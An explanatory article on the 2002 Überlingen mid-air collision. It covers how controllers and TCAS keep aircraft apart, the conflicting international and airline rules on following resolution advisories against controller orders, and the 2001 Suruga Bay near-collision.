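# The Überlingen mid-air collision and the conflict between controller and TCAS

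## How controllers and TCAS keep aircraft apart

On 1 July 2002, at 21:35:32 UTC (23:35 local time), a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided at 34,890 feet, just north of Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people aboard died. Bashkirian Airlines was flying the Tupolev from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and DHL was flying the Boeing from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich began telling the Tupolev crew to descend. As he finished speaking, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft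 Accidents Investigation (BFU), is the main record of the encounter, which the bureau reconstructed from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of one TCAS computer.

The controller and TCAS had the same purpose, but they worked from different equipment, at different ranges, and largely without reference to each other.

### Levels, clearances and separation

An airliner's altimeter measures air pressure. At cruising height all crews set it to the same standard pressure, so local weather causes the same error for all aircraft in the same area. Only the difference between two aircraft's readings matters for avoiding a collision. Pilots and controllers express the reading in hundreds of feet as a flight level (FL), so FL 360 is about 36,000 feet.

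Flight planning separates traffic before anyone speaks on the radio. Eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones, according to the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). The Tupolev was flying west at FL 360. The Boeing was flying almost due north at the same level because its captain had requested that level and the controller had approved it.

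That approval was a clearance, the controller's permission to fly a given route at a given level. A crew keeps to its clearance until the controller changes it. In a typical exchange, the Boeing's captain called Zurich while climbing through FL 260. The controller gave him a four-digit code for his transponder (the radio that answers radar interrogations with the aircraft's code and altitude), cleared him straight to a radio beacon further north and up to FL 320, and a few minutes later cleared him to FL 360. An instruction to descend also amends the clearance, and crews carry out such instructions many times a day without asking for reasons.

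Controllers use clearances to maintain separation, the minimum distance between two aircraft. In Zurich in 2002, this was either 1,000 feet vertically or 5 nautical miles (NM) horizontally on radar. The centre's manual raised the horizontal figure to 7 NM when the radar system ran in a reduced "fallback" mode, as it did that night. Two jets converging at 700 knots cover nearly 12 NM in a minute, the time an aircraft descending at a normal 1,000 feet per minute takes to produce 1,000 feet of separation. The controller therefore has to find the conflict while the aircraft are still far apart.

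A computer system on the ground, the short-term conflict alert (STCA), projects radar tracks forward and warns the controller when two aircraft are about to lose separation. The warning appears on the screen, and at Zurich there is also a sound. At the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe, the STCA went off 128 seconds before the collision. But the warning reaches only a controller, who still has to work out a remedy and transmit it, and a crew then has to hear it and act.

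### Why TCAS works without the ground

Pilots can also look out for other aircraft through the window. This was the only protection in the first years of aviation, but it works poorly at jet speeds. BFU calculated that the Boeing, seen from the Tupolev's cockpit, would have spanned about 1.5 milliradians 56 seconds before the collision, the same as a 1.5 mm bead seen from a metre away, and only 2.3 milliradians 20 seconds later. An aircraft on a collision course looks small until the last few seconds, when it grows very fast. At night the crews could see each other's lights sooner, but they could not reliably judge height or flight path from lights against a dark sky.

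After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, airlines and authorities began searching in earnest for a last resort when controllers failed to keep aircraft apart. *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), a booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the unsuccessful early designs. The first needed no cooperation from the other aircraft, so they could not stop two pilots from dodging the same way. Later ones worked in staged encounters, but would have raised far too many needless alarms around busy airports and protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. The design that the FAA adopted in 1981 avoided the need for matching equipment by interrogating the transponders that aircraft already carried for controllers' radar.

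TCAS uses neither ground radar nor the aircraft's own navigation equipment, so it can still serve as a backup when a fault in either one misleads the controller. It is not completely independent, because controllers and TCAS both rely on transponders and the altitudes they report. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, and a wrong altitude report can make it fail.

ICAO, the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, required controllers to give aircraft with TCAS the same service as aircraft without it, and to disregard TCAS when preventing collisions. Controllers also could not see TCAS instructions on their screens. The airborne units could transmit them to the ground, but in 2002 nobody had activated that link for the control centres, so a controller learned of an instruction only if a pilot reported it by radio. Both choices are defensible as ways of keeping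 a safety net separate from the system it backs up, but together they meant that a controller could issue an order without knowing that TCAS was about to contradict it.

After an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978, the FAA stepped up its work on collision avoidance. Congress made TCAS II compulsory after a DC-9 and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, also in California, in 1986. It later extended the first deadline, and passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats had to carry the system in US airspace by the end of 1993. The European states chose 1 January 2000 for turbine aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum take-off mass above 15,000 kg, with a transition period to 31 March 2001 and individual exemptions until 30 September of that year. The requirement was to extend to aircraft with more than 19 seats or above 5,700 kg on 1 January 2005. The European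 mass criterion covered freighters such as the DHL Boeing, which the 1989 American rule for passenger aircraft did not. ICAO's worldwide requirement began only in 2003.

Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. The Tupolev's operator fitted it only to aircraft it sent to regions where TCAS was compulsory. On the night of the collision, however, both aircraft had a TCAS 2000 from the American manufacturer ACSS, which met the standard for TCAS II version 7.

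### From transponder reply to advisory

A TCAS II installation consists of a computer, a Mode S transponder, antennas above and below the fuselage, a control panel, a cockpit display and a loudspeaker. An airliner has only one TCAS computer, and the rules allow an airline to fly an aircraft for up to ten days with the system out of order.

An aircraft's transponder broadcasts its unique address once a second. When the TCAS unit on another aircraft receives the address, it interrogates the transponder on 1030 MHz, and the transponder replies on 1090 MHz. The unit gets the range from the time the reply takes, the bearing from a directional antenna, and the altitude from the reply's contents. It repeats this every five seconds for distant aircraft and every second for near ones, and uses successive replies to calculate how fast the two aircraft are closing and how fast the other is climbing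 or descending. According to BFU, the coverage extends up to 40 NM ahead, 20 NM to each side, 15 NM behind and about 9,000 feet above and below.

Bearing is the weakest of TCAS's measurements, and Katz and colleagues note that it is hard to estimate from the signals and that its errors persist from one moment to the next. TCAS uses bearing to place symbols on the traffic display and to screen out aircraft that will pass well to one side. Its avoidance manoeuvres are all vertical because airliners manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally and can stay on their route while climbing or descending.

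From the tracks the computer predicts the closest point of approach (CPA), the moment and place at which the two aircraft will be nearest to each other, and it issues its warnings according to the time left until then. Distance alone would make a bad trigger, since 5 NM lasts 25 seconds for two jets closing at 710 knots and six minutes for a jet that overtakes another at 50. The approximation that engineers use for the remaining time has the name tau:

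$$\tau\ \text{(seconds)} = \frac{\text{range (NM)}}{\text{closing speed (knots)}} \times 3600$$

A second tau, for height, is the vertical distance divided by the vertical closing speed. TCAS issues a warning only when both taus meet the criteria for the aircraft's altitude band. Above FL 200 the limit is 48 seconds for a traffic advisory (TA), which alerts the crew to a possible threat, and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory (RA), which tells them how to avoid it. The limits are shorter at lower altitudes because longer warning times in crowded airspace would cause many more false alarms.

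Two aircraft that converge very slowly can come dangerously close while tau remains large. The designers therefore added fixed distance limits, which at cruising levels are 1.3 NM and 850 feet for a TA and 1.1 NM and 700 feet for an RA. The vertical limits are smaller than the 1,000 feet that controllers keep between aircraft, so aircraft in level flight with proper vertical separation do not set off warnings as they pass.

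Over Lake Constance the two aircraft were level and within about 50 feet of the same height. They met the vertical condition from the start, and only the range remained to be tested. BFU derived a closing speed of between 702 and 718 knots from three sets of data, and the Tupolev's TCAS memory held the distances, so the timing is easy to check:

| Advisory | Limit above FL 200 | Distance when issued | Time to CPA at 718 kt | Time to CPA at 702 kt | Actual time to collision |
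|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA | 48 s | 9.94 NM | 49.8 s | 51.0 s | 50 s |
| RA | 35 s | 7.11 NM | 35.6 s | 36.5 s | 36 s |

Both advisories came within a second or two of the nominal limits. The small excess is roughly consistent with the correction for slow encounters, which brings the warning forward slightly, and with data being stored every two seconds. On this evidence, the two units gave their warnings on time. The RA came when the aircraft were still more than 7 NM apart, well outside the controller's normal minimum of 5 NM. Although TCAS is a last resort, it can intervene between fast converging jets before they breach the normal horizontal minimum.

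When TCAS issues a TA, a voice in the cockpit calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns into a yellow circle. The crew should look for the traffic and prepare for an RA, but they should not manoeuvre yet. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review of the accident for training, gives two reasons: the display is too imprecise to steer by, and such a manoeuvre would not be coordinated with the other aircraft.

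If the threat persists, the computer selects an RA in two steps. It first selects the sense, upward or downward. To do this, it projects the other aircraft's path to the CPA, projects its own aircraft in a standard climb and a standard descent, and compares the vertical distances. It normally selects the sense that gives the larger distance, but it avoids sending an aircraft through the other's altitude if it can get enough distance (600 feet at cruising levels) without crossing. It then selects the weakest advisory that still achieves that distance, which may only limit an existing climb or descent. For two aircraft in level flight at the same height, the advisory was a full "climb" or "descend".

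At Überlingen, the transponders on both aircraft reported altitude in steps of 25 feet, and the Boeing was only one or two steps lower than the Tupolev. TCAS therefore assigned the descent to the Boeing and the climb to the Tupolev, so that their paths would not cross.

Two TCAS units avoid choosing the same direction by exchanging messages over the Mode S link once a second for as long as the RA lasts. A unit that has selected "up" transmits a message that restricts the other to "down". Usually one unit detects the threat slightly before the other, and the later one takes the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same instant, the unit with the higher Mode S address changes its selection. At Überlingen the two RAs were simultaneous as far as the data can show, at 21:34:56. The Boeing had the higher address, so its unit would have switched if the directions had matched,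 but they were already opposite, with "descend, descend" in the Boeing and "climb, climb" in the Tupolev.

What this exchange coordinates is the advisories. It gives neither unit any assurance that the other crew will comply.

After issuing an RA, the computer keeps recalculating every second. Once the aircraft have enough vertical distance, it weakens the advisory, and when the danger is over, the voice announces "clear of conflict". If the predicted distance remains too small, it strengthens the advisory to "increase climb" or "increase descent". Version 7 could also reverse the sense of an RA, but only under narrow conditions. The two units choose the sense jointly, but each issues "increase" advisories from its own extrapolation, which is why the Boeing's crew received theirs 14 seconds after the first RA and the Tupolev's crew only after 28 seconds.

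### What the pilot has to do

On these two aircraft, TCAS could advise the pilots but could not move the controls. According to the BFU, the computer gives a spoken command and a visual indication of the required climb or descent. The pilot flying then disconnects the autopilot and carries out the manoeuvre by hand while the other pilot monitors. The visual indication appears on the vertical speed indicator, a dial that shows the rate of climb or descent. For a "climb" advisory, a green arc marks 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute and everything below that is red, so the pilot climbs at a rate that brings the needle into the green.

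The computer's projections assume that the pilot begins the manoeuvre within five seconds of the RA, changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of about a quarter of gravity, and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. For an "increase" advisory, they assume that he responds within two and a half seconds, uses up to 0.35 g, and reaches 2,500 feet per minute. According to the FAA's accident review, the crew should reach 1,500 feet per minute within the five seconds, but according to the BFU and the FAA's own booklet, they should start the manoeuvre within that time. The second reading must be right, because the Boeing's pilot switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the RA and needed at least twelve seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, and the BFU judged that he had reacted correctly.

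In a standard response with the 36 seconds available here, the crew takes five seconds to react and the aircraft takes about three to accelerate to 1,500 feet per minute. Holding that rate for the remaining time puts it some 730 feet from its original level. If both crews respond, the aircraft pass with more than 1,400 feet between them. If only one responds and the other stays level, the distance still exceeds the 600 feet that the logic aims for, so the design tolerates one crew doing nothing. But if that crew instead moves in the same direction as the other aircraft, every foot it climbs or descends takes away a foot that the other crew has gained.

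The designers knew of this weakness. In simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about eight even when only one of the two aircraft had the system. The FAA reports safety studies in which TCAS cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but the studies also found that it would itself cause some near-collisions. The FAA's figure holds only if the other aircraft reports its altitude accurately and does not manoeuvre in a way that defeats the advisory, and if the pilot responds as the system's design requires. Software could not ensure that both crews met these conditions, so the BFU considered clear and unambiguous instructions to crews an essential prerequisite for the system.

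## What pilots were told before July 2002

Five years before the collision, ICAO sent its member states guidance that pilots should follow the RA when it conflicted with a controller's instruction. But the guidance was in a list of training objectives, not in the rules of the air or the operating procedures for pilots, and it bound neither crew.

ICAO writes for states rather than pilots, and the rank of a document determines how far it binds a state. The annexes to the international civil aviation convention contain Standards, which a state must apply unless it notifies ICAO of a difference. The Procedures for Air Navigation Services (PANS) rank below the Standards, and attachments and letters offer guidance. Each state then makes its own rules, and each airline writes the manuals its pilots work from. Crews would have known their company's manuals and training material but, as the BFU pointed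 out, not all the literature on TCAS.

### ICAO's texts

Annex 2, *Rules of the Air*, ranked highest. It required an aircraft with the right of way to hold its heading and speed, but left its captain responsible for taking whatever action would best avert a collision. ICAO had added that this could include manoeuvres based on RAs. The clause allowed, but did not require, a pilot to depart from the right-of-way rules because of an RA, and it did not cover a controller's instructions. Two months after the accident, ICAO's letter to states, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), still described the system's role under Annex 2 as assisting the captain in choosing the best course of action.

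An attachment to the fourth volume of Annex 10 warned that manoeuvres opposite to the sense of an RA may reduce vertical separation and therefore "must be avoided", especially when both aircraft have coordinated RAs. The BFU found the warning adequate and clear but badly placed, since Annex 10 covers telecommunications equipment and consists mainly of technical specifications. The warning was also only guidance material, despite the word "must".

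PANS-OPS, Doc 8168 (the BFU report prints the number as 8186), was the natural place for an instruction to pilots. Its chapter on ACAS first described the system as an aid and stated that nothing in the procedures should prevent captains from exercising their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Under the procedures that followed, pilots told by an RA to change their flight path had to scan the airspace they were about to enter and change the path no more than the RA required. A pilot who deviated from a controller's instruction because of an RA had to notify the controller as soon as practicable and promptly return to the instruction once the conflict was over.

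That last item implies that an RA can justify departing from an instruction, so PANS-OPS permitted pilots to do so but did not require it. It also lacked the warning, which ICAO put into a later draft, that controllers may unknowingly issue instructions contrary to an RA. The BFU concluded that the chapter left pilots a choice that the design of TCAS cannot accommodate.

PANS-ATM, Doc 4444, required that once a pilot reported an RA manoeuvre, the controller not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reported returning to the clearance. The controller also stopped being responsible for separating the aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre as soon as it left its clearance to comply with the RA. Without the pilot's report, the controller had no reason to stop issuing instructions, and the document gave no advice to a pilot who heard an order that contradicted the RA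 before he could report.

ICAO's State letter on training of 8 August 1997 directly addressed what a pilot should do on simultaneously receiving an RA and a conflicting instruction from air traffic control: "the pilot should follow the RA". ICAO had drawn up the letter's training objectives after evaluations in the United States, Japan and Europe traced several operational problems to poor pilot training. A pilot who decided not to follow an RA was not to change his vertical speed in the opposite direction. Airlines had to specify when a crew need not follow an RA, in line with their national authority's advice, rather than leave this to the crew's discretion.

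The letter also explained why ignoring an RA endangers the other aircraft. Coordination restricts the direction that the other aircraft's ACAS can choose, and this restriction remains even if the crew does nothing. The other aircraft's ACAS is then less effective than it would have been against an aircraft with no ACAS. Pilots were to practise their responses in a simulator or on an interactive computer program, which would also demonstrate the consequences of manoeuvring against an RA.

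The BFU lists this letter among the documents published before the accident but gives it the reference AN 11/19-02/82, which belongs to the letter that ICAO sent on 30 August 2002 with the 1997 objectives attached. The BFU's extract includes the item on reacting within five seconds but omits the one on conflicting instructions. The BFU later stated that ICAO documents contained no clear directive for such a conflict. That is too strong, because the omitted item was one, though only as a "should" in training guidance. When ICAO reminded states in August 2002 which provisions already existed, this item was the only one it could cite for that exact case.

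### Clearer guidance in Europe and the United States

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators drew up common requirements, adopted ICAO's sentence on conflicting instructions almost word for word in their Leaflet 11 of 1998. The Royal Aeronautical Society later told EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, that the leaflet had been the preferred single reference on the subject for several years. The leaflet was guidance, and its revised edition, JAA's *Guidance for Operators on Training Programmes* (2005), kept the heading "Temporary Guidance". The BFU gave the leaflet no legal significance in the accident because neither Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator held its certificate, nor Russia belonged to the JAA.

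The FAA's advisory circular AC 120-55B, of October 2001, told the pilot flying to respond to an RA immediately. It allowed exceptions only when the response would endanger the flight, or when the crew had definitely seen the aircraft that caused the RA and could assure separation from it. A controller's order was not an exception. The FAA added that a crew that did not respond was effectively taking responsibility for the safety of the flight. The circular was not legally binding on either aircraft, but the Boeing's operator based its training on it, with the Bahraini authority's approval.

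German rules mattered more that night because the collision happened in German airspace. The German *Aeronautical Information Publication*, the official handbook for flying there, advised pilots to follow all RAs unless they could see the traffic and decided they did not need to deviate. Even then, it advised them never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA, since TCAS might be coordinating with another aircraft without the pilot's knowledge. The BFU called this guidance out of date and not clear enough. That seems harsh, since the guidance did not allow a pilot with a "climb" RA to descend.

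The bureau's criticism of the German Air Traffic Order, the actual regulation, was stronger. Section 13 kept the pilot responsible for avoiding a collision and extended this responsibility to manoeuvres based on "recommendations" from equipment on board. One could read it as a duty to follow the RA regardless of right of way, or as an option to depart from both the RA and the right-of-way rules.

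### The manufacturer and the two operators

Both operators based their training and procedures on a *Pilots Guide* that the manufacturer of the TCAS 2000 published in English and Russian. The guide introduced the system as a "backup" to air traffic control and to looking out of the window. The BFU objected that pilots could take this to mean that the controller has priority. The designers meant a backup that takes over when the main system is present but has failed, but the word can also mean something to use only when the main system is absent.

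The guide's chapter on pilot responsibilities was far more definite. If an RA was inconsistent with the current clearance, the pilot had to follow the RA without delay or modification, unless he invoked "Emergency Pilot Authority". He could follow both where possible, for instance by climbing for an RA while still turning onto the radio beam that leads to the runway. If one required a climb and the other a descent, the guide favoured the RA.

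The Boeing operator's manual, in a section dated February 2002, told crews to begin the required manoeuvre immediately and never to fly contrary to an RA. They could disregard an RA only if they had positively identified the traffic and it was absolutely clear that they did not need to deviate. Boeing's training manual for the type was slightly weaker. It allowed any "safer course of action" that visual contact justified, and described manoeuvring against an RA as "not recommended". Neither manual gave the captain a reason to follow the controller instead of the RA, although the BFU noted that neither strictly mandated compliance, since both left the final decision to him.

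The Tupolev's flight manual was much harder to follow, because its guidance on TCAS was spread over several passages with different dates:

- A passage of December 1999 named visual observation and the correct execution of all controllers' instructions as "the most important tool" for avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional instrument.
- Another passage of the same date told crews to follow the system's advisories. Under the heading "Attention" it prohibited manoeuvres contrary to them, but it also required the crew to get contact with the conflicting traffic before following an RA.
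- A general section of July 2000 left the final decision on an RA to the captain, and warned that manoeuvring against TCAS could lead to a collision.
- A table of March 2001 gave the correct response to "climb, climb", but in a column headed "Recommendation to the crew".

The translations add to the difficulty. The BFU renders the passage on controllers in one place as making TCAS an additional instrument, and in another as saying that TCAS will help if the crew has no link with air traffic control. The second version makes TCAS little more than a substitute for a lost radio connection. The BFU also translates the prohibition as a ban on contrary manoeuvres, but the Russian sentence it prints literally forbids crews to carry out *commands* opposite to those TCAS issues. That ban would naturally cover a controller's order to descend when TCAS commanded a climb. The manual explicitly ranked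 the ground proximity warning above TCAS, but it did not include the controller in that ranking.

### Russia's rule on right of way

Russia had published a difference from Annex 2 that would have had both aircraft manoeuvre against their RAs. Under the ICAO and German rules, when two aircraft converge at about the same height, the one that has the other on its right gives way. The Boeing had the Tupolev on its right, so it would have had to give way while the Tupolev held its course. Under the Russian rule, the pilot who sees the other aircraft on his left descends, and the one who sees it on his right climbs. Over Lake Constance, the Boeing would therefore have climbed and the Tupolev would have descended, which matched the controller's order to the Tupolev.

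A few days after the crash, the German broadcaster DW reported that the Russian pilot might have been flying by different rules from the rest of Europe. But Russian rules did not apply in German airspace, and the BFU held that right of way had no practical significance in this encounter because neither crew could judge the other's flight path by eye in the dark. The BFU also did not include the Russian rule among its possible reasons for the captain's decision. There is no evidence that the rule made a descent feel natural, although it may have.

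### Contradiction or silence

The table applies each text to the Tupolev's situation, a "climb" RA against a controller's order to descend.

| Document | Wording on RAs | Legal force | Answer it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2 | RA manoeuvres are among the actions that may "best avert collision" | Standard, binding on states | Captain decides |
| ICAO Annex 10, Attachment A | Opposite manoeuvres "must be avoided" | Guidance | Do not descend |
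| PANS-OPS, Doc 8168 | "Best judgement and full authority" | ICAO procedure, below a Standard | May climb; captain decides |
| PANS-ATM, Doc 4444 | Controller stands back after a report | ICAO procedure, for controllers | None for the pilot |
| State letter, 1997 | "Should follow the RA" | Proposed training objectives | Climb |
| JAA Leaflet 11 | Same as the State letter | Guidance; neither state a member | Climb |
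| FAA AC 120-55B | Respond immediately, two exceptions | Advisory; basis of the Boeing crew's training | Climb |
| German handbook | Follow RAs; never manoeuvre opposite | Official guidance for German airspace | Climb, or at least do not descend |
| German Air Traffic Order | RAs are "recommendations" | Law in German airspace | Unclear |
| TCAS 2000 *Pilots Guide* | "Backup", but "must follow" | None; basis of both operators' training | Climb |
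| Boeing operator's manual | Act immediately; never fly contrary | Company instruction to the Boeing crew | Climb |
| Tupolev flight manual | Controllers' instructions most important; contrary manoeuvres prohibited | Company instruction to the Tupolev crew | Both "descend" and "do not descend" |

The BFU concluded that the rules were not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory. The table supports the first two points. Annex 2 and PANS-OPS, the two ICAO texts a pilot or national regulator would check first, did not specify what a pilot must do when a controller's instruction conflicts with TCAS. According to DW, European officials nevertheless insisted after the crash that international rules obliged pilots to follow the onboard system and ignore conflicting advice from the ground, a claim that overstates a sentence in a training annex.

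Outright contradiction is rarer. The BFU considered the State letter partly inconsistent with Annex 2 and PANS-OPS. The letter did conflict with PANS-OPS on one point, because it did not let the crew decide to disregard an RA, while PANS-OPS gave the captain full authority. The texts that the BFU praised also left room for judgement, but limited it to stated circumstances, as the FAA's two exceptions show. The ban in Annex 10 is also compatible with PANS-OPS, because a captain can exercise his authority without manoeuvring against the RA.

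The rules in the Tupolev manual cannot be reconciled in this way. To carry out all of the controller's instructions, a crew had to descend, which the prohibition did not allow. Treating the RA as a mere recommendation would at most have allowed the crew to stay level, which would also have disobeyed the controller.

ICAO's share of the blame for this is less certain. The BFU attributed the faults in national and company rules to those in ICAO's, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* summarised the finding in the same way. But ICAO's vague provisions allowed the Tupolev manual's wording without requiring it. The JAA and the FAA had produced clear guidance under the same provisions, and ICAO's examples of national and regional documents that told crews to follow an RA immediately included a British publication from 1994.

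Even the clearer texts did not expressly cover a crew who had already begun to obey the controller when the RA came. The State letter and Leaflet 11 covered instructions that arrive at the same time as an RA, and PANS-ATM covered those that might follow a pilot's report. Read literally, the State letter's rule for a pilot who rejects an RA prohibited only *changes* of vertical speed in the wrong direction, so it did not clearly require the pilot to stop a descent already under way. The Tupolev's pilot was pushing the control column forward when TCAS announced "climb, climb".

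## The near-collision over Suruga Bay, January 2001

The captain of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had faced the same situation seventeen months before Überlingen. On 31 January 2001, at about 15:55 local time (06:55 UTC), he had just begun descending on a controller's order when TCAS instructed him to climb, but he kept descending. A Japan Airlines DC-10 on a crossing course was descending too, because its crew were following their RA. The aircraft narrowly missed each other over Suruga Bay, south of the Japanese city of Yaizu.

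Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed the encounter from flight data, radar, recorded radio traffic and interviews. It could not use either cockpit voice recorder because both had recorded over the encounter before the aircraft parked. The 747, flight 907, had left Tokyo's Haneda airport for Naha with 427 people aboard. The DC-10, flight 958, was carrying 250 people from Pusan in South Korea to Tokyo's Narita airport.

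### How the controllers forgot flight 958

A 26-year-old trainee was handling the radio for the sector. He was qualified on another sector and had been training on this one for four months. He rated his proficiency at about four out of ten. A supervisor was watching over him, and a third controller coordinated with neighbouring sectors. In the nine minutes before 06:52, the trainee handled up to 14 aircraft and made 37 transmissions.

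An American Airlines flight took up much of the trainee's attention. It was cruising at FL 390, the level flight 907 had planned to use, and he cleared flight 907 to climb there before moving the American aircraft. He then called the American crew twice without an answer, because they were still on the previous sector's frequency. Meanwhile, the DC-10's crew reported at FL 370. The trainee acknowledged the call and forgot the aircraft. Seconds earlier he had sent Japan Airlines flight 952 on to its next controller, and the commission thought he might have confused the two flight numbers. It did not think the workload was beyond him.

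When the traffic eased, the supervisor went over the trainee's work with him. Neither checked the screen again for conflicts, and she too had forgotten flight 958.

The ground system's conflict alert should have come three minutes before the aircraft lost their required separation, which at these levels was 5 NM or 2,000 feet. It came only 34 seconds before, at 06:54:15, because the projected tracks did not converge until flight 907 began a left turn near Yaizu.

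### From the alert to the crossing

The trainee decided to have flight 958 descend. The commission considered this the right choice, since the DC-10 was level and the 747 was climbing. But he addressed the order to flight 907. The commission attributed the slip to stress and to a screen on which the lines joining the two aircraft to their labels had crossed. If he had used the right flight number, his order would have agreed with the "descend" RA that the DC-10's TCAS issued a few seconds later.

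He gave the order between 06:54:27 and 06:54:32. The 747's captain switched off the autopilot and began to reduce thrust. At 06:54:34 the DC-10's crew received "descend, descend, descend", and a second later the 747's crew received "climb, climb, climb". One of the 747's pilots was reading back the controller's order at that moment, so the control centre's tape recorded the RA behind his voice. The controllers could have caught the mistake from the flight number in the readback, but neither did. The supervisor later remembered hearing something like an alert in the background.

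The 747 was still climbing when the RA came. It reached about 37,200 feet before it began to descend, within a few seconds of when the DC-10 did.

The trainee saw that flight 958 was not descending and told it to turn right, first to a heading of 130° and then to 140°. He got no reply. The 747's microphone had stayed open for a second or two and blocked the airline's name in the first call, and the DC-10's captain remembered no instruction at all. A turn would not have conflicted with the "descend" RA. The commission calculated that a prompt response to the first call would have taken the DC-10 across the 747's path 0.67 to 1.01 NM ahead of it, but the second call came too late to help.

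At 06:54:49 the DC-10's TCAS strengthened its advisory to "increase descent", and the captain extended the speed brakes fully. Six seconds later the supervisor took over the radio and ordered flight 957 to descend, but there was no flight 957 in the area. She then told flight 907 to climb to FL 390. This was the first instruction to the 747 that matched its TCAS advisory, but the crew did not respond to it. At 06:55:06 the 747's TCAS issued an "increase climb" advisory while the aircraft was descending through about 36,200 feet.

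By then both crews were manoeuvring by eye. The DC-10's pilots could see the top of the 747's fuselage, and both pulled back on their controls at almost the same time. The 747's captain judged that the aircraft would collide if he did nothing more, and pushed the nose down to almost 11° below the horizon. The 747 passed under the DC-10 at about 06:55:11, at between 35,500 and 35,700 feet.

The captain estimated the vertical gap at ten metres. Accounts of the final report give 20 to 60 metres vertically and 105 to 165 metres horizontally. The recorded flight levels contain some error but fit the larger vertical figures. They show that the 747 was 100 feet (30 metres) lower one second before the crossing and 200 feet (61 metres) lower at the crossing.

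The dive threw service carts and people without fastened seat belts against the cabin ceiling. Vertical acceleration reached −0.55 g, and one cart broke through the ceiling panels and stayed above them until landing. The commission's figures by severity add up to 100 injured people on the 747, including seven passengers and two cabin attendants with serious injuries. Its figures by date of reporting add up to 106. The first count was 42, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), and it rose as passengers reported milder injuries. Nobody on the DC-10 was hurt.

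### Why the captain kept descending

The captain had seen the DC-10's contrail from about 40 NM away and later found the aircraft on his TCAS display. When the order came, he assumed the controller knew the whole traffic situation and wanted him to pass below the DC-10. In fact, the trainee had noticed the DC-10 only about ten seconds earlier and believed he was speaking to its crew.

The captain also feared that raising the nose to climb without enough thrust would stall his aircraft. He had already reduced thrust to begin the descent, and he expected the engines to recover slowly in the thin air at 37,000 feet. His first officer, who was sitting behind him, also thought that a climb would have been extremely dangerous.

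The commission tested these beliefs in a flight simulator. Engines that had run down completely did need about 20 seconds to regain climb thrust at that height, but the 747's engines had only begun to slow when the RA came and would have needed about ten. In the simulation, an aircraft that followed the RA reached about 37,800 feet by the time of the crossing, which would have put it about 800 feet above the DC-10 even if the DC-10 had stayed level.

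The 747 could also have exchanged speed for height. The commission calculated the gain by treating the loss of kinetic energy as a gain in potential energy:

$$\Delta h = \frac{v_1^2 - v_2^2}{2g} = \frac{253^2 - 236^2}{2 \times 9.8} \approx 424\ \text{m} \approx 1{,}390\ \text{ft}$$

The two speeds, in metres per second, correspond to slowing from 290 to 260 knots indicated airspeed. Elsewhere the commission gives the starting speed as 280 knots, which would reduce the gain to roughly 900 feet. Even 900 feet is well above the 300 to 500 feet that the FAA says a crew typically has to deviate from its assigned altitude to satisfy an RA.

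So the captain was wrong about what his aircraft could do, but he had had little chance to learn otherwise, because his simulator training in TCAS manoeuvres had taken place at 5,000 or 11,000 feet. His concerns about performance were reasons to climb gently or level off, rather than to descend. The commission similarly concluded that he should have followed the RA as far as he could, even if he doubted that the aircraft would reach the required rate of climb.

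The captain also trusted what he could see. The DC-10 looked roughly level to him after it had begun to descend, and the commission considered it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's movements by eye at that speed and height until it is very close. A small downward arrow appeared beside the DC-10's symbol on the TCAS display 17 seconds before the crossing. Late in the investigation, the first officer said he had called out that the DC-10 was descending. The commission thought this likely, but the captain had not registered it. A trainee with 303 flying hours was in the co-pilot's seat, and the first officer could not easily read the display from his own seat.

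Japan Airlines' rules required a pilot to comply with an RA immediately "unless he considers it unsafe to do so", without explaining what counted as unsafe. A captain who feared a stall could use that exception to justify disregarding an RA. The aircraft's flight manual warned that disregarding an RA could defeat the other crew's response, but the operating manual that pilots used routinely did not. A company video seminar in 1998 had covered the danger of following a controller against an RA, and the captain had had the chance to attend. The commission thought that one seminar was not enough to make a pilot remember the point, and concluded that the captain had not sufficiently understood the risk.

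### What ICAO was told, and when

The commission submitted an interim report to the Japanese transport minister on 22 June 2001 and published it the same day. As The Japan Times reported, the report already established that the 747's pilot had followed the controller and continued his descent after TCAS prompted him to climb. The accompanying proposals to the Japanese government concerned awareness between controllers and crews, controllers' training, and a study of what happened when TCAS issued RAs. The commission published a draft of its factual findings in December 2001 and heard nine witnesses in public on 17 January 2002.

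The final report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen. In it, the commission recommended that ICAO make two changes to PANS-OPS. The first was to state explicitly that pilots must comply with an RA and that manoeuvring against one is dangerous. The second was to specify when pilots should tell the controller that they are departing from an instruction. On 13 July the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, citing the Japanese press, reported that the commission wanted pilots to follow the system even against a controller's orders.

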